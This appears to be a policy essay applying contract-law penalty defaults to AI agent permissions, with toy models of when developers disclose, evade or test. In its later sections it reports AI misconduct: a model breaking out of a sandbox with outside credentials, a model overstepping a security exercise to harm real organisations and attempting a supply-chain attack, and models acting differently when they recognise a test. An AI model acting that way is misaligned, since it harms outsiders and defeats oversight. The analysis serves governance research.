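| Yes | No | Low compensation |
| Yes | Yes | Either |
| No | Yes | Full compensation |
| No | No | Neither |

A change in transport technology can stop a penalty default from revealing information. The high-damage miller in Gloucester gained 50 by asking for precautions that cost 10. If the shaft goes by a railway whose precautions cost 58, they are still worth taking because they prevent an expected loss of 60, but the miller gains only 2 by asking for them. If asking costs 10, the miller stays silent, and the *Hadley* rule reveals nothing about the millers, even though they and the law are the same. Schwartz and Scott expect that railways, trucks and aircraft, and their many kinds of customers, would need many different defaults.

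Schwartz and Scott's argument also applies to majoritarian defaults, which require just as much information. They imagine that two-thirds of electronics firms prefer one termination clause and value it at 100 each, while the rest prefer another and value it at 220 each. The minority's clause is the better default because it creates more total value. But if the minority firms would also gain 50 each from the majority's clause, that clause becomes the better default. Schwartz and Scott would leave the choice of terms to the parties and to the small stock of general rules that courts have developed case by case. In their account, a court learns that a rule is acceptable when parties in one trade after another leave it in place. This is a poor test of a penalty default, which succeeds when the parties it targets replace it.

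In the FSU Law Review symposium, Oren Bar-Gill calculated the best cap on damages for a competitive market with a continuous range of customers. He found that the cap should be well above the average customer's loss when the parties can communicate easily. It should be lower if sellers have better technology for performing the contract, and higher if customers are more alike. A drafter could use these results to adjust a cap in the right direction, but would still need market data to set the figure.

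In *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, Ayres had answered a similar complaint from Posner. He argued that lawmakers in a particular setting can reasonably judge which problem is most pressing, such as a customer who relies too heavily on a promise or a supplier who knows too little. He called the disagreement largely empirical. Lawmakers need to know more when the case is closer. If speaking gains a miller 50 and costs 10, rough estimates of both are enough. The railway example needs better estimates, but less is at stake because the rule can gain at most 2 per high-damage shipment, even if speaking is free.

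### Whether courts should try to extract information

Even a court with perfect information might have reasons not to use a penalty default. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone (2026) argues that a contract is a joint decision, which the two parties must make in good faith, about what justice requires between them. In Stone's view, efficiency-based accounts treat contractual duties as if they were owed to society at large, and imply that a party may break its promise whenever that would do more good overall. On this view, a court that fills a gap should give the parties a fair starting point for settling their own dispute, rather than use their case to give future parties a reason to reveal information.

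On this view, majoritarian defaults are attractive because they show the parties what is fair in a typical case but leave open what is special about theirs. Stone thinks this defense survives Schwartz and Scott's objection because it doesn't require a court to find the rule that maximizes welfare across a varied market.

Stone also reads the zero-quantity rule differently from Ayres and Gertner, as a rule that courts apply because they have no neutral way to choose a missing quantity, without aiming to penalize anyone. The practical result is often the same. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an employer had promised an architect a "fair share" of his profits, and New York's highest court declined to determine the share. Stone approves because the parties had never agreed on one.

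The two readings can diverge when one party exploits the gap. The farmer who keeps quiet about the missing number of crates benefits from a rule that automatically voids the contract. Stone would be willing to resolve doubts against a party who had been vague on purpose, as a remedy for bad faith. That would discourage the opportunism that worried Ayres and Gertner, but a court would have to determine what the farmer was thinking, which it doesn't have to do under the zero-quantity rule.

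### Which objections apply to a regulator or platform

Posner's claim is about contract law, so it doesn't bear on whether a regulator, or a platform that hosts many AI agents, could create a penalty default. In the same FSU Law Review symposium, Bradley Karkkainen described "regulatory penalty defaults" in American environmental law. These defaults apply only if a company fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own.

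Maskin's discount depends on a contract between the two sides and on compensation that leaves the informed party no worse off for disclosing what it knows. But a developer that discloses that its office agent often sends confidential mail to the wrong person may lose customers and face lawsuits, and a token discount would not make up for that. Outsiders who receive the misdirected mail have no contract with the developer through which to offer a discount. It also remains difficult to make an announcement credible, whoever asks for it.

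Adler's objection requires only that a party knows it is costlier or more dangerous than it appears and gains when others treat it as average, so it can apply even where the parties are not commercial equals. The developer of an unreliable agent could accept narrow permissions rather than disclose the unreliability, especially if disclosure would also raise its insurance premiums or put off buyers of the restricted version.

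Schwartz and Scott limit their argument to businesses whose contracts do not harm outsiders. A regulator setting one rule for office assistants, shopping agents and coding tools would face at least as much variety as the drafters they discuss, though it could hold hearings and commission studies. Schwartz and Scott also accept that good defaults are easier to write for a narrow field. Their example is Delaware corporate law, where a specialist court repeatedly sees the same kinds of case. A rule about one permission in one industry would be closer to Delaware corporate law than to a code for every sale of goods in the country.

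Stone's objection is weaker where third parties are at risk, because Stone holds that the parties to a contract have authority only over questions that do not affect anyone else's rights. It is stronger for matters that concern only the developer and the business buying the agent, such as who pays when the agent drafts a bad letter.

The theory of penalty defaults is clearest where many suppliers compete, and Schwartz and Scott call the working of these defaults in imperfectly competitive markets "poorly understood". Market power complicates applying the theory to AI agents, because almost all the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on models from three companies.

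## Applying the model to AI agents

The Gloucester miller knew what a late delivery of the shaft would cost, bore the penalty for staying silent, and could tell the one carrier able to prevent the delay. With an AI agent, several companies may share the knowledge and the penalty, and the disclosure could go to anyone from a single user to the general public.

### Who knows, who bears the restriction and who receives the disclosure

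Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a chain of parties behind an agent, from the model's maker through a cloud provider and the deployer to the user. These parties have different information. The office agent's developer has the test results, while the deployer knows which mailboxes the agent will read and whether a clerk will check its letters. A disclosure condition that covered only the developer would reveal error rates for test mail but not what mail the agent will actually handle.

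The restriction also costs both companies something. Suppose permission to send mail is worth 70 to the developer in extra sales and 30 to the deployer in saved labor, and disclosure would cost them 55 and 35 respectively. Together they would gain 10 by disclosing, but the deployer would lose 5, so it would refuse. The developer can get the deployer to agree by cutting its price by a little more than 5. So if the two companies can bargain, the restriction doesn't have to fall mainly on the one that holds the information.

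*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, partly so that policymakers can write better-targeted rules. Recipients could use an office agent's error rates in different ways.

| Recipient | What it could do with the error rates | Main limitation |
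|---|---|---|
| User | Check letters before they go out, or keep sensitive files away from the agent | Often has no say in which agent the firm uses |
| Deployer | Compare products, negotiate the price, or have staff approve each message | Bears little of the harm to outsiders |
| Platform | Compare many agents and keep the restriction on those without a disclosure | May sell a competing agent |
| Regulator | Order more tests, warn deployers or change the rule | Needs staff who understand the tests |
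| Public | Let researchers, journalists and insurers compare developers | Competitors can read the disclosure too |

### Where agents differ from the miller

A contract default matters only when something goes wrong. The silent miller would discover the cap on compensation only if the shaft was late, which had a one-in-five chance of happening. A software restriction, by contrast, blocks the office agent the first time it tries to send an email. This partly answers Ayres and Gertner's worry that a penalty cannot prompt people to discuss a risk they have never imagined, since the developer will notice a blocked tool without having to foresee anything. But the disclosure condition still depends on which risks its author thought of. If it covers only misdirected mail, it will not reveal that the agent sometimes accepts a supplier's terms without authority.

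Both parties to a contract must agree to replace a default, but a developer that controls a software restriction can remove it alone, without disclosing anything. The scheme therefore needs either someone else to control the restriction, such as the company that makes the operating system, or a law that punishes the developer for lifting it before disclosure.

The people an agent harms may have no contract with anyone in the chain. In July 2026, OpenAI models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* notes that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI instead of suing. A small supplier that receives a mistaken order from an office agent is unlikely to be offered a partnership. Tort law gives outsiders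 some protection, because a company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

The miller's disclosure led the carrier to take precautions that protected the miller, but a developer's disclosure may lead a deployer to protect only itself. Suppose the permission to send mail is worth 100 to the developer and the deployer together, but the agent's mistakes cost outsiders 120. The deployer could read accurate error rates, accept them, and let the agent send mail. The disclosure would have worked as intended, but society would be worse off. This is one reason to make some restrictions mandatory.

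The miller also spoke up to get more protection, while the developer wants more authority for its agent, which gives the recipient less reason to trust the developer's report. In the earlier example, a low-damage miller that claimed to be high-damage would have paid 50 for carriage it could get for 30. It had no reason to lie, so the carrier could believe a miller that asked for full cover. Every developer would like to report a low error rate, and a false report has no penalty unless someone checks it. A permission rule therefore needs verification, whereas the *Hadley* rule can sort millers by their choices alone.

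Under *Hadley*, the customers with the most at stake disclose first, but with AI agents, the developers of the safest products will usually go first because they have the least to lose from disclosure.

### The developer's choice

Ayres and Gertner's high-damage miller speaks when staying with the default costs more than speaking (f_H > c_H). A developer must also weigh the harm that the disclosed facts do to its business and the cost of getting the permission some other way. The version below extends their model in a way not taken from the literature, and its numbers are invented.

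Let B be the value to the developer of wider authority for its agent. Let c be the cost of preparing the disclosure, including any tests, and s the loss from what the disclosure reveals. Finally, let w be the cost of getting the authority without disclosing, which depends on the engineering of the restriction and on the rules for leaving it. The developer has three options:

- Disclosing yields B − c − s.
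- Evading the rule yields B − w.
- Accepting the restriction yields 0.

The developer discloses when

B > c + s and w > c + s.

The first condition makes disclosure better than staying restricted, and the second makes it better than evasion. For example, suppose one agent has B = 100, c = 15 and s = 40. A riskier agent has the same B and c, but its s is 95 because its test results would drive away more customers. Disclosure costs the first agent's developer 55 in total and the second's 110.

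| Agent | w | Gain from disclosing | Gain from evading | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer (s = 40) | 30 | 45 | 70 | Evades |
| Safer (s = 40) | 80 | 45 | 20 | Discloses |
| Riskier (s = 95) | 80 | −10 | 20 | Evades |
| Riskier (s = 95) | 110 | −10 | −10 | Stays restricted |

When w is 80, the safer developer discloses and the riskier one evades. Both agents end up sending mail, but the public has test results only for the safer one. To prevent evasion, w has to exceed B or c + s, whichever is smaller. That threshold is 55 for the safer agent and 100 for the riskier one, so a value of w that deters a careful developer from using a loophole may not deter a careless one.

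When w is 110, the safer agent gets its permission and the riskier agent does not. The riskier developer's test results stay private, but its agent cannot send anything. In the contract model, it is a failure when a high-damage miller stays silent, because the shaft travels without the care it needs. With AI agents, the restriction protects outsiders even when the developer discloses nothing.

Withholding a more valuable permission does not always lead the riskier developer to disclose. If B rises to 120 and w is 80, this developer would gain 10 by disclosing but 40 by evading. If w is above 110, a larger B does lead it to disclose. The rule would then let a risky agent send mail because its developer had disclosed the risk, and any protection would have to come from whoever read the disclosure.

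Adler's high-value customer fits the same inequality, with B = 2, s = 5.76 (the lost subsidy) and c = 0. The main difference for AI agents is that s can be much larger, because it includes lawsuits and lost customers as well as a higher price.

A developer may not know s or c when it chooses, because it has to run the tests to learn what they reveal. It may also prefer not to find out. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that the parties best placed to foresee harmful AI behavior currently have the least incentive to do so.

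### Changing the recipient to reduce the loss

Some of s is a loss that the rule should impose on the developer, such as losing customers who learn that its agent misdirects mail. But s also includes harm that serves no purpose, such as a competitor copying the developer's test methods or system design. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes disclosure to an independent auditor in a way that protects trade secrets, which would reduce that kind of harm.

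Suppose 35 of the riskier developer's loss of 95 comes from competitors reading its disclosure. If it discloses to an auditor that publishes only the error rates, s falls to 60. The auditor's fee raises c from 15 to 25, but the total cost of disclosure still falls from 110 to 85. At w = 110, the developer now gains 15 by disclosing, where before it preferred to stay restricted. If the auditor also kept the error rates secret, s would fall further, but deployers would have no error rates to compare.

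Legal immunity would reduce the part of s that comes from lawsuits. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, describes offering companies immunity in exchange for measures such as third-party audits and transparency disclosures. In principle, companies that no longer fear lawsuits can be open about their practices. Immunity and permission rules both reward developers for disclosing, but immunity takes away legal claims that injured people might otherwise have, which a permission rule can leave intact.

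The recipient can also affect B. Suppose a platform controls the permission and sets its fee after reading the disclosure. The safer developer has already borne its cost of 55 by then, so it would pay any fee below 100 for the permission. A fee of 50 would leave it 5 worse off than if it had stayed restricted. A developer that expects this will not disclose, for the same reason that a miller facing a single carrier may hide how much it has at stake. The platform can avoid the problem by publishing a fixed fee in advance and keeping to it.

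### What silence tells an observer

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers will disclose even unflattering facts without a rule that makes them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids false advertising. A buyer who takes q units at price p gets

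θF(q) − pq,

where θ is the product's quality and F is a function that rises more slowly as q grows. The buyer does not know θ and keeps buying until the expected value of one more unit equals its price. Better news about quality therefore leads to a larger order, and the salesman's commission rises with the size of the order.

Milgrom found that if communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that only very bad news goes unreported. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* credits this "unravelling result" to both Milgrom and the economist Sanford Grossman, whose paper also appeared in 1981, and notes that the result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep disclosures truthful.

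Suppose five developers sell office agents that misdirect 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 emails in every 10,000. Deployers know these five rates but not which agent has which. If nobody discloses, deployers assume the average of 6 for every agent, so the developers with rates of 2 and 4 gain by publishing. The remaining three then average 8, so the developer with a rate of 6 publishes too. The last two average 9, so the developer with a rate of 8 also publishes. Deployers can now infer that the developer who hasn't published has a rate of 10.

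The process stops earlier if disclosure is expensive. Suppose a developer gains 10 for each reduction of 1 in the rate that deployers assume, and disclosure costs 15. The developers with rates of 2, 4 and 6 still publish. The developer with a rate of 8 would gain only 10 by correcting an assumed rate of 9, so it stays silent. Deployers can still infer that a silent developer has a rate of 8 or 10.

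The 2025 AI Agent Index shows that market pressure alone has left many gaps in developers' public safety information. If unravelling worked well for AI agents, there would be little need for restrictions to force disclosure.

A restriction could contribute to unravelling, because s depends on what observers think of a silent developer. The riskier developer's s was 95 on the assumption that silence did it no harm. Suppose the safer developers disclose, and customers become suspicious enough of the others that silence alone costs the riskier developer 60. Disclosing would then cost it only a further 35 in lost business, or 50 including preparation. Compared with staying silent and restricted, it would gain 50 by disclosing but only 20 by evading at w = 80, so it would now disclose.

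This depends on observers being able to read silence as a bad sign, which is hard when some developers do not want the permission. A company that sells drafting software to law firms may have an excellent agent and no interest in letting it send mail. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have risky agents, and w is high enough to prevent evasion. Safer developers disclose if they want the permission, and risky ones never do. If a share v of the safer developers have no use for it, the chance that a silent developer's agent is risky is

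0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8v).

If every safer developer wants the permission, v is zero and every silent developer has a risky agent. If 40 percent do not want it, 32 safer developers stay silent along with the 20 risky ones, and the chance that a silent developer's agent is risky falls to 38 percent. If 90 percent do not want it, the chance is 22 percent, barely above the 20 percent an observer would have assumed before anyone chose. Suspicion then does a silent developer little harm, so s stays high and the riskier developers have no new reason to disclose. They can also claim that they never wanted the permission. Silence is even harder to interpret if some developers have never run the tests.

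A developer's silence is therefore most informative when the rule withholds a permission that almost every developer wants. For office agents, permission to send email is probably a better one to withhold than permission to place large orders, because many firms would leave large orders to staff anyway.

Even sellers of good products can stay silent in an ordinary market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A restriction would give a well-regarded developer more reason to disclose, because it would lose the permission by staying silent. The article mainly concerns sellers that do not know what their audience wants. For example, an agent that often asks for approval may suit a law firm but annoy a travel agency. A developer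 that cannot tell which will read its disclosure may prefer not to mention the feature, even though it is not a fault.

### Earlier proposals for AI

"A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation for AI Systems," by Yew and Hadfield-Menell, is the direct precedent for using penalty defaults with AI. It appeared in July 2022 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

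In the MIT thesis *A Systems-Level Analysis of Algorithmic Regulation*, Yew (2023) considered how to design regulation for new technologies that rewards efforts to make harm more foreseeable. This bears on Ayres and Gertner's worry that a penalty default may discourage people from acquiring knowledge. A disclosure condition for agents could avoid this problem by requiring the results of specified tests, so that a developer could not reduce its obligations by skipping them.

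A more detailed proposal, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026, Institute for Law and AI), argues that the US Congress should ban the executive branch from using certain types of AI in especially sensitive areas unless Congress approves the specific deployment. These "Protected Use Cases" could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines data from many agencies, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to scrutinize opponents and ignore allies.

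To get an exemption from the ban, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal. It would describe the AI system, its safeguards and its test results, and specify who may use it, for what purposes, and what later modifications are allowed. Congress would negotiate changes and then vote on an ordinary law that permits this deployment and leaves the ban in place for all others. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

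O'Keefe starts with a ban because Congress cannot write rules in advance for every design choice, but can more easily assess claims about a particular system. The same reasoning supports an information-forcing default for commercial agents, although O'Keefe's own comparison is with Senate confirmation of senior officials.

That comparison points to an important difference from a penalty default. The miller got full cover by disclosing and paying the higher price, while the president could disclose everything and still be refused. Let p be the chance of approval, and suppose the executive bears c and s whatever Congress decides. Disclosure is then better than accepting the ban when

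pB > c + s,

and better than evading it when

w > c + s + (1 − p)B.

With the safer developer's figures of B = 100, c = 15 and s = 40, disclosure is worthwhile only if the chance of approval exceeds 55 percent. If w is 80 and the chance is 80 percent, disclosing yields 25 and evading yields 20. If the chance falls to 70 percent, disclosing yields only 15, so evading is better. Discretion makes disclosure less attractive, but it also lets Congress refuse a deployment that would harm outsiders more than it helps the government.

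Several details of the plan would be useful for commercial agents too. Under O'Keefe's plan, testing and development would be approved in advance, since an agency cannot report test results for a system it is not allowed to test. An office agent would need permission to send mail in a test environment for the same reason. Congress would also fund prototypes generously, which lowers c. Each approval could allow security fixes and interface changes while prohibiting new, riskier uses. Developers update commercial agents often, so a disclosure condition would need a similar rule about which updates require a new disclosure.

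O'Keefe thinks the most compelling objection is that a polarized and gridlocked Congress would have to judge complex technical systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also observes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee government AI. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with separate majority and minority staff, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure facilities for assessing classified systems, but concedes that these resources are unlikely to revive Congress by themselves. Gridlock would leave the ban in force, which protects the public from abuse but could block useful systems. Gridlock would also lower p, and an executive that came to expect refusal would have little reason to submit proposals.

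## What developers know about their agents and what can be checked

The developer of an office agent knows which tools it has connected to the agent, but may have little idea how the agent will handle an unfamiliar firm's mail. A restriction affects these two kinds of knowledge very differently.

### Who holds what

| Information | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design (tools, data access, safeguards, commissions) | Knows what it built, though not always how a supplier's model works | Knows its own settings and the data it has connected |
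| Test results | Knows them if it ran the tests | Usually has only its own trials |
| Incident and usage records | Sees what passes through its servers and what customers report | Sees its own logs, if the product keeps them |
| Behavior in new settings | Can estimate from tests and past use | Knows the setting better than the agent |

Companies are most certain of the facts about how they designed their agents. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the more expensive offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. The company knows about the deal without testing the agent and could describe it in a sentence, so a penalty default suits this kind of fact well.

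Test results are harder to interpret. Suppose the office agent misdirects 6 emails in every 10,000, and each mistake is independent of the others. In a test of 1,000 emails, it would make no mistakes about 55 percent of the time. If the developer ran the test three times and published only the best result, it could report a perfect score about 91 percent of the time. A disclosure condition therefore has to require developers to report every run and to use a sample large enough to catch rare mistakes.

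A test result also applies only to the version tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A buyer therefore needs to know which safeguards were on during the test.

Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 agent products they studied, 10 give users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit. A deployer using one of those 12 may have few records to disclose. Sometimes an outsider learns of an error first, such as a supplier who receives a mistaken order.

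Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* divides the information problem into two stages. Before choosing an agent, a business may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialized task. Afterwards, it may not know whether the agent did the task well, especially if success is hard to measure. Economists associate the first stage with *adverse selection*, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad, and the second with *moral hazard*, in which nobody can properly check the work.

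Kolt describes an information imbalance between the user and the AI agent, but a penalty default needs one between the developer and everyone else. A human agent has a legal duty to tell its principal, the person it acts for, important facts that it knows or should know. Kolt notes that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. The developer faces the same difficulty, so pressure on the developer will not reveal all the information that Kolt's users lack.

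### What developers publish

Casper, Bailey and colleagues found in *The AI Agent Index* (2025) that developers published ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found much the same in the next edition, where 25 of 30 products had no published results from internal safety tests. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own *system cards*, documents in which a developer describes a system's tests, risks and safeguards.

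Public information was missing most often for enterprise products, the category that would include the office agent. They lacked it in 66 percent of the safety fields, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. The products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one field each.

These figures don't prove that developers are hiding anything, because Staufer and colleagues used public material and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. Nine products had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without corresponding safety results, so their developers can evidently run tests. A restriction could prompt them to run the missing safety tests or release results they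 already have.

The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much a large developer can disclose. One test placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The card also covers agent safety, including prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

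But this card describes a model, and a firm may buy an office agent that another company has built on that model. How often the agent picks the wrong recipient depends partly on the address book, mail tool and instructions that the other company added. The firm would also need a disclosure from that company.

### What nobody can foresee

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network as a security exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also attempted a supply-chain attack, which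 tampers with software that other people rely on.

AISI specializes in testing such models, and has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. Had a rule required Anthropic to disclose everything it knew in June, Anthropic would have given a warning only if it had already seen similar behavior.

The incident made the behavior testable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A disclosure condition written today could require this test, but such conditions will often be written only after an incident.

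Courts face a related problem, because negligence law generally holds a company responsible only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Rane argues that users should not have to foresee what an AI system will do. People tend to predict it as they would predict another person, but it can act in ways no person would. In one trial, Anthropic's Claude was asked to stock an office vending machine and filled it with tungsten cubes. Developers cannot predict every such act either, but they know to expect strange ones and have the resources to study them. In a recent lawsuit over a fatal crash, the jury was not convinced by Tesla's argument that the driver should have stepped in when its Autopilot system made a mistake.

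Under Rane's proposal, the law would presume that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior and that AI systems are unsuitable where their decisions could well harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of the system's behavior, releasing data and code that others can check, and letting independent testers test it on a representative sample of its actual uses. The proposal resembles a penalty default because the developer starts under an unfavorable rule and can escape it by disclosing information.

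A forecast can be useful without predicting individual acts. With enough data, the office agent's developer can estimate how many emails the agent will misdirect in offices like the ones tested, even though the developer cannot know which ones. The estimate is less useful to a hospital if all the test emails came from law firms.

### When the model recognizes the test

Test results predict real behavior less well if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

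The system card reports how often the model showed strong signs of treating an audit as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. Using tools that examine the model's internal workings, Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

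A deployer can learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated, partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

Real use provides better evidence, but an office agent that cannot send mail produces no record of how it sends mail. A regulator could allow a limited pilot, for instance with one consenting firm and a clerk who checks every message, and make the resulting records part of the disclosure condition.

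### Whether the rule leads to more testing

A restriction could discourage developers from learning about their agents, as Ayres and Gertner feared, or make them run tests they would otherwise skip. Which effect prevails depends largely on how the condition for lifting the restriction is worded.

Permission to send mail is worth 100 to the developer, and a test of the agent costs 10. The test has a 70 percent chance of a good result. Disclosing a bad result would drive away so many customers that the developer would rather leave the agent restricted.

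| Condition for lifting the restriction | Value without testing | Value with testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose any results you have | 100 | 60 | Skips the test |
| Disclose the result of a specified test | 0 | 60 | Tests |
| The same, but a bad result costs 250 even if the developer stays restricted | 0 | −15 | Skips the test |

Under the first condition, a developer with no results can truthfully say so and receive the permission. Testing can only hurt its chances of getting the permission, so it would skip even a free test, which would lower its payoff from 100 to 70. It would test only if testing had other benefits worth more than 40, such as finding faults it could fix before customers complained.

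The second condition removes the advantage of ignorance. The developer tests if the chance of a good result, multiplied by the value of the permission, exceeds the cost of the test. A developer that already suspects its agent is bad may still skip the test. With a 5 percent chance of a good result, it would spend 10 for an expected gain of 5.

The third condition accounts for the chance that a bad result becomes known outside the company. Someone suing over an earlier version might obtain the test report and use it to show that the developer knew about the problem. In the example, this possibility stops the developer from testing once the harm from a bad result exceeds 200. The law could bar the use of failed tests in lawsuits, but this would hurt injured people who need the evidence. Or it could penalize ignorance too. Rane wants courts to ask what a developer should have known, so that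 willful blindness is no defense. If skipping the test added 20 to the developer's expected legal bills, testing would again be the better choice, at −15 against −20.

Specifying tests gives the developer no new reason to look for problems outside the list. A regulator might also require disclosure of "any other known risks", but that requirement, like the first condition, would reward the developer for not looking.

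### Making a disclosure credible

A developer can also run the required test and lie about the result. The riskier developer from the earlier example would pay 15 to prepare a disclosure and get a permission worth 100, and a false report would spare it the 95 in lost business. Lying therefore gains it 85, and it will be honest only if

qL > 85,

where q is the chance that someone discovers the lie and L is what the developer then loses.

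Liability for false statements raises L. If q is 10 percent, L has to exceed 850. A small company with assets of 400 cannot pay that, so no fine will deter it unless q rises above 21 percent. The company could instead post a *bond*, a sum that it forfeits if its statement proves false. A bond ensures that the money is available, but a small company may struggle to raise it. An insurer could put up the money, but would want to examine the agent first.

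A sworn statement puts a named executive at legal risk as well as the company, which helps when the company has little to lose. It works well for facts about the agent's design, such as whether the developer takes commission from sellers. It works less well for test results, because an executive could truthfully swear that the agent passed a test when it passed only one run out of three. Executives who fear prosecution may also avoid learning about the failed runs.

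Audits raise q, and if an audit raises it to 50 percent, L needs to exceed only 170. An auditor with access to the developer's systems can count the test runs, compare the published figures with the originals and confirm which safeguards were on. An audit's value depends heavily on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. The reviewers, who work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto right makes published reviews less informative, because readers never see the ones that a developer has blocked. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

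Auditing usage records may also become harder. An auditor who wants to know why an agent sent a confidential file can read the reasoning text that the model wrote before acting, but that text may not explain the action properly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make an agent's misbehavior detectable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A plain log of which files the agent opened and where it sent them doesn't depend on the model's account.

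Oaths, fines and most audits deal with whether a developer is reporting what it knows. Outside testers can discover things the developer does not know, so giving them access is the most useful of these methods when the developer has not looked hard. The degree of access varies. For its pre-deployment evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had access to the model and some company information under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A later METR assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information. Outside testers also have to deal with models that recognize tests, and AISI's experience shows that outside testers' experiments can harm people who never agreed to take part.

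A bond that depends on the outcome can make a forecast credible, even though none of these methods can show that the forecast is true when the developer makes it. Suppose a developer predicts that its agent will misdirect no more than 5 emails in 10,000 during its first year, and forfeits 500 if the rate is higher. A developer that sees a 5 percent chance of missing the target expects to lose 25, so it will accept the bond in return for a permission worth 100. A developer that sees a 60 percent chance expects to lose 300, so it will decline. Their choices separate them, as the *Hadley* rule separates millers, without anyone having to prove what either developer believed.

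An overconfident developer would also post the bond, so the method reveals only what developers believe about their agents, which may be wrong. Someone also has to count the misdirected emails. The deployer has the best records, but it has a reason to report mistakes that never happened if it receives the forfeited money, and it may not bother to count if it receives nothing.

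## Evidence on whether people keep default settings

The developer of an office agent has little reason to disclose its test results if it can persuade customers to turn off the restriction. The pressure to disclose therefore depends on how readily people change default settings.

Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, calls a default *sticky* if more people stay with it than would have chosen it otherwise, and *slippery* if fewer people stay with it than lawmakers intended. Customers have to keep the office agent's restriction until the developer discloses, so it needs to be sticky, even though lawmakers want the parties to leave a penalty default. A mandatory rule would ensure that customers keep it, but lawmakers who want to preserve customers' freedom to choose have often relied on a sticky default instead.

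### Why people stay with a default

Jeffrey Brown, Anne Farrell and Scott Weisbenner surveyed employees who had stayed with a default retirement plan, and Willis reports some of the reasons they gave. About 38 percent had never got around to choosing, 28 percent lacked information about their options, 20 percent believed their employer had endorsed the default, and 19 percent did not know they could change it.

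Some people keep the default for good reasons. An employee who will leave the company before the pension vests gains nothing by filling in a form, and 13 percent gave this reason. Others keep the default because they would blame themselves more for a bad result if they had acted than if they had done nothing. For example, some parents skip a vaccine even though they know that skipping it is riskier than giving it.

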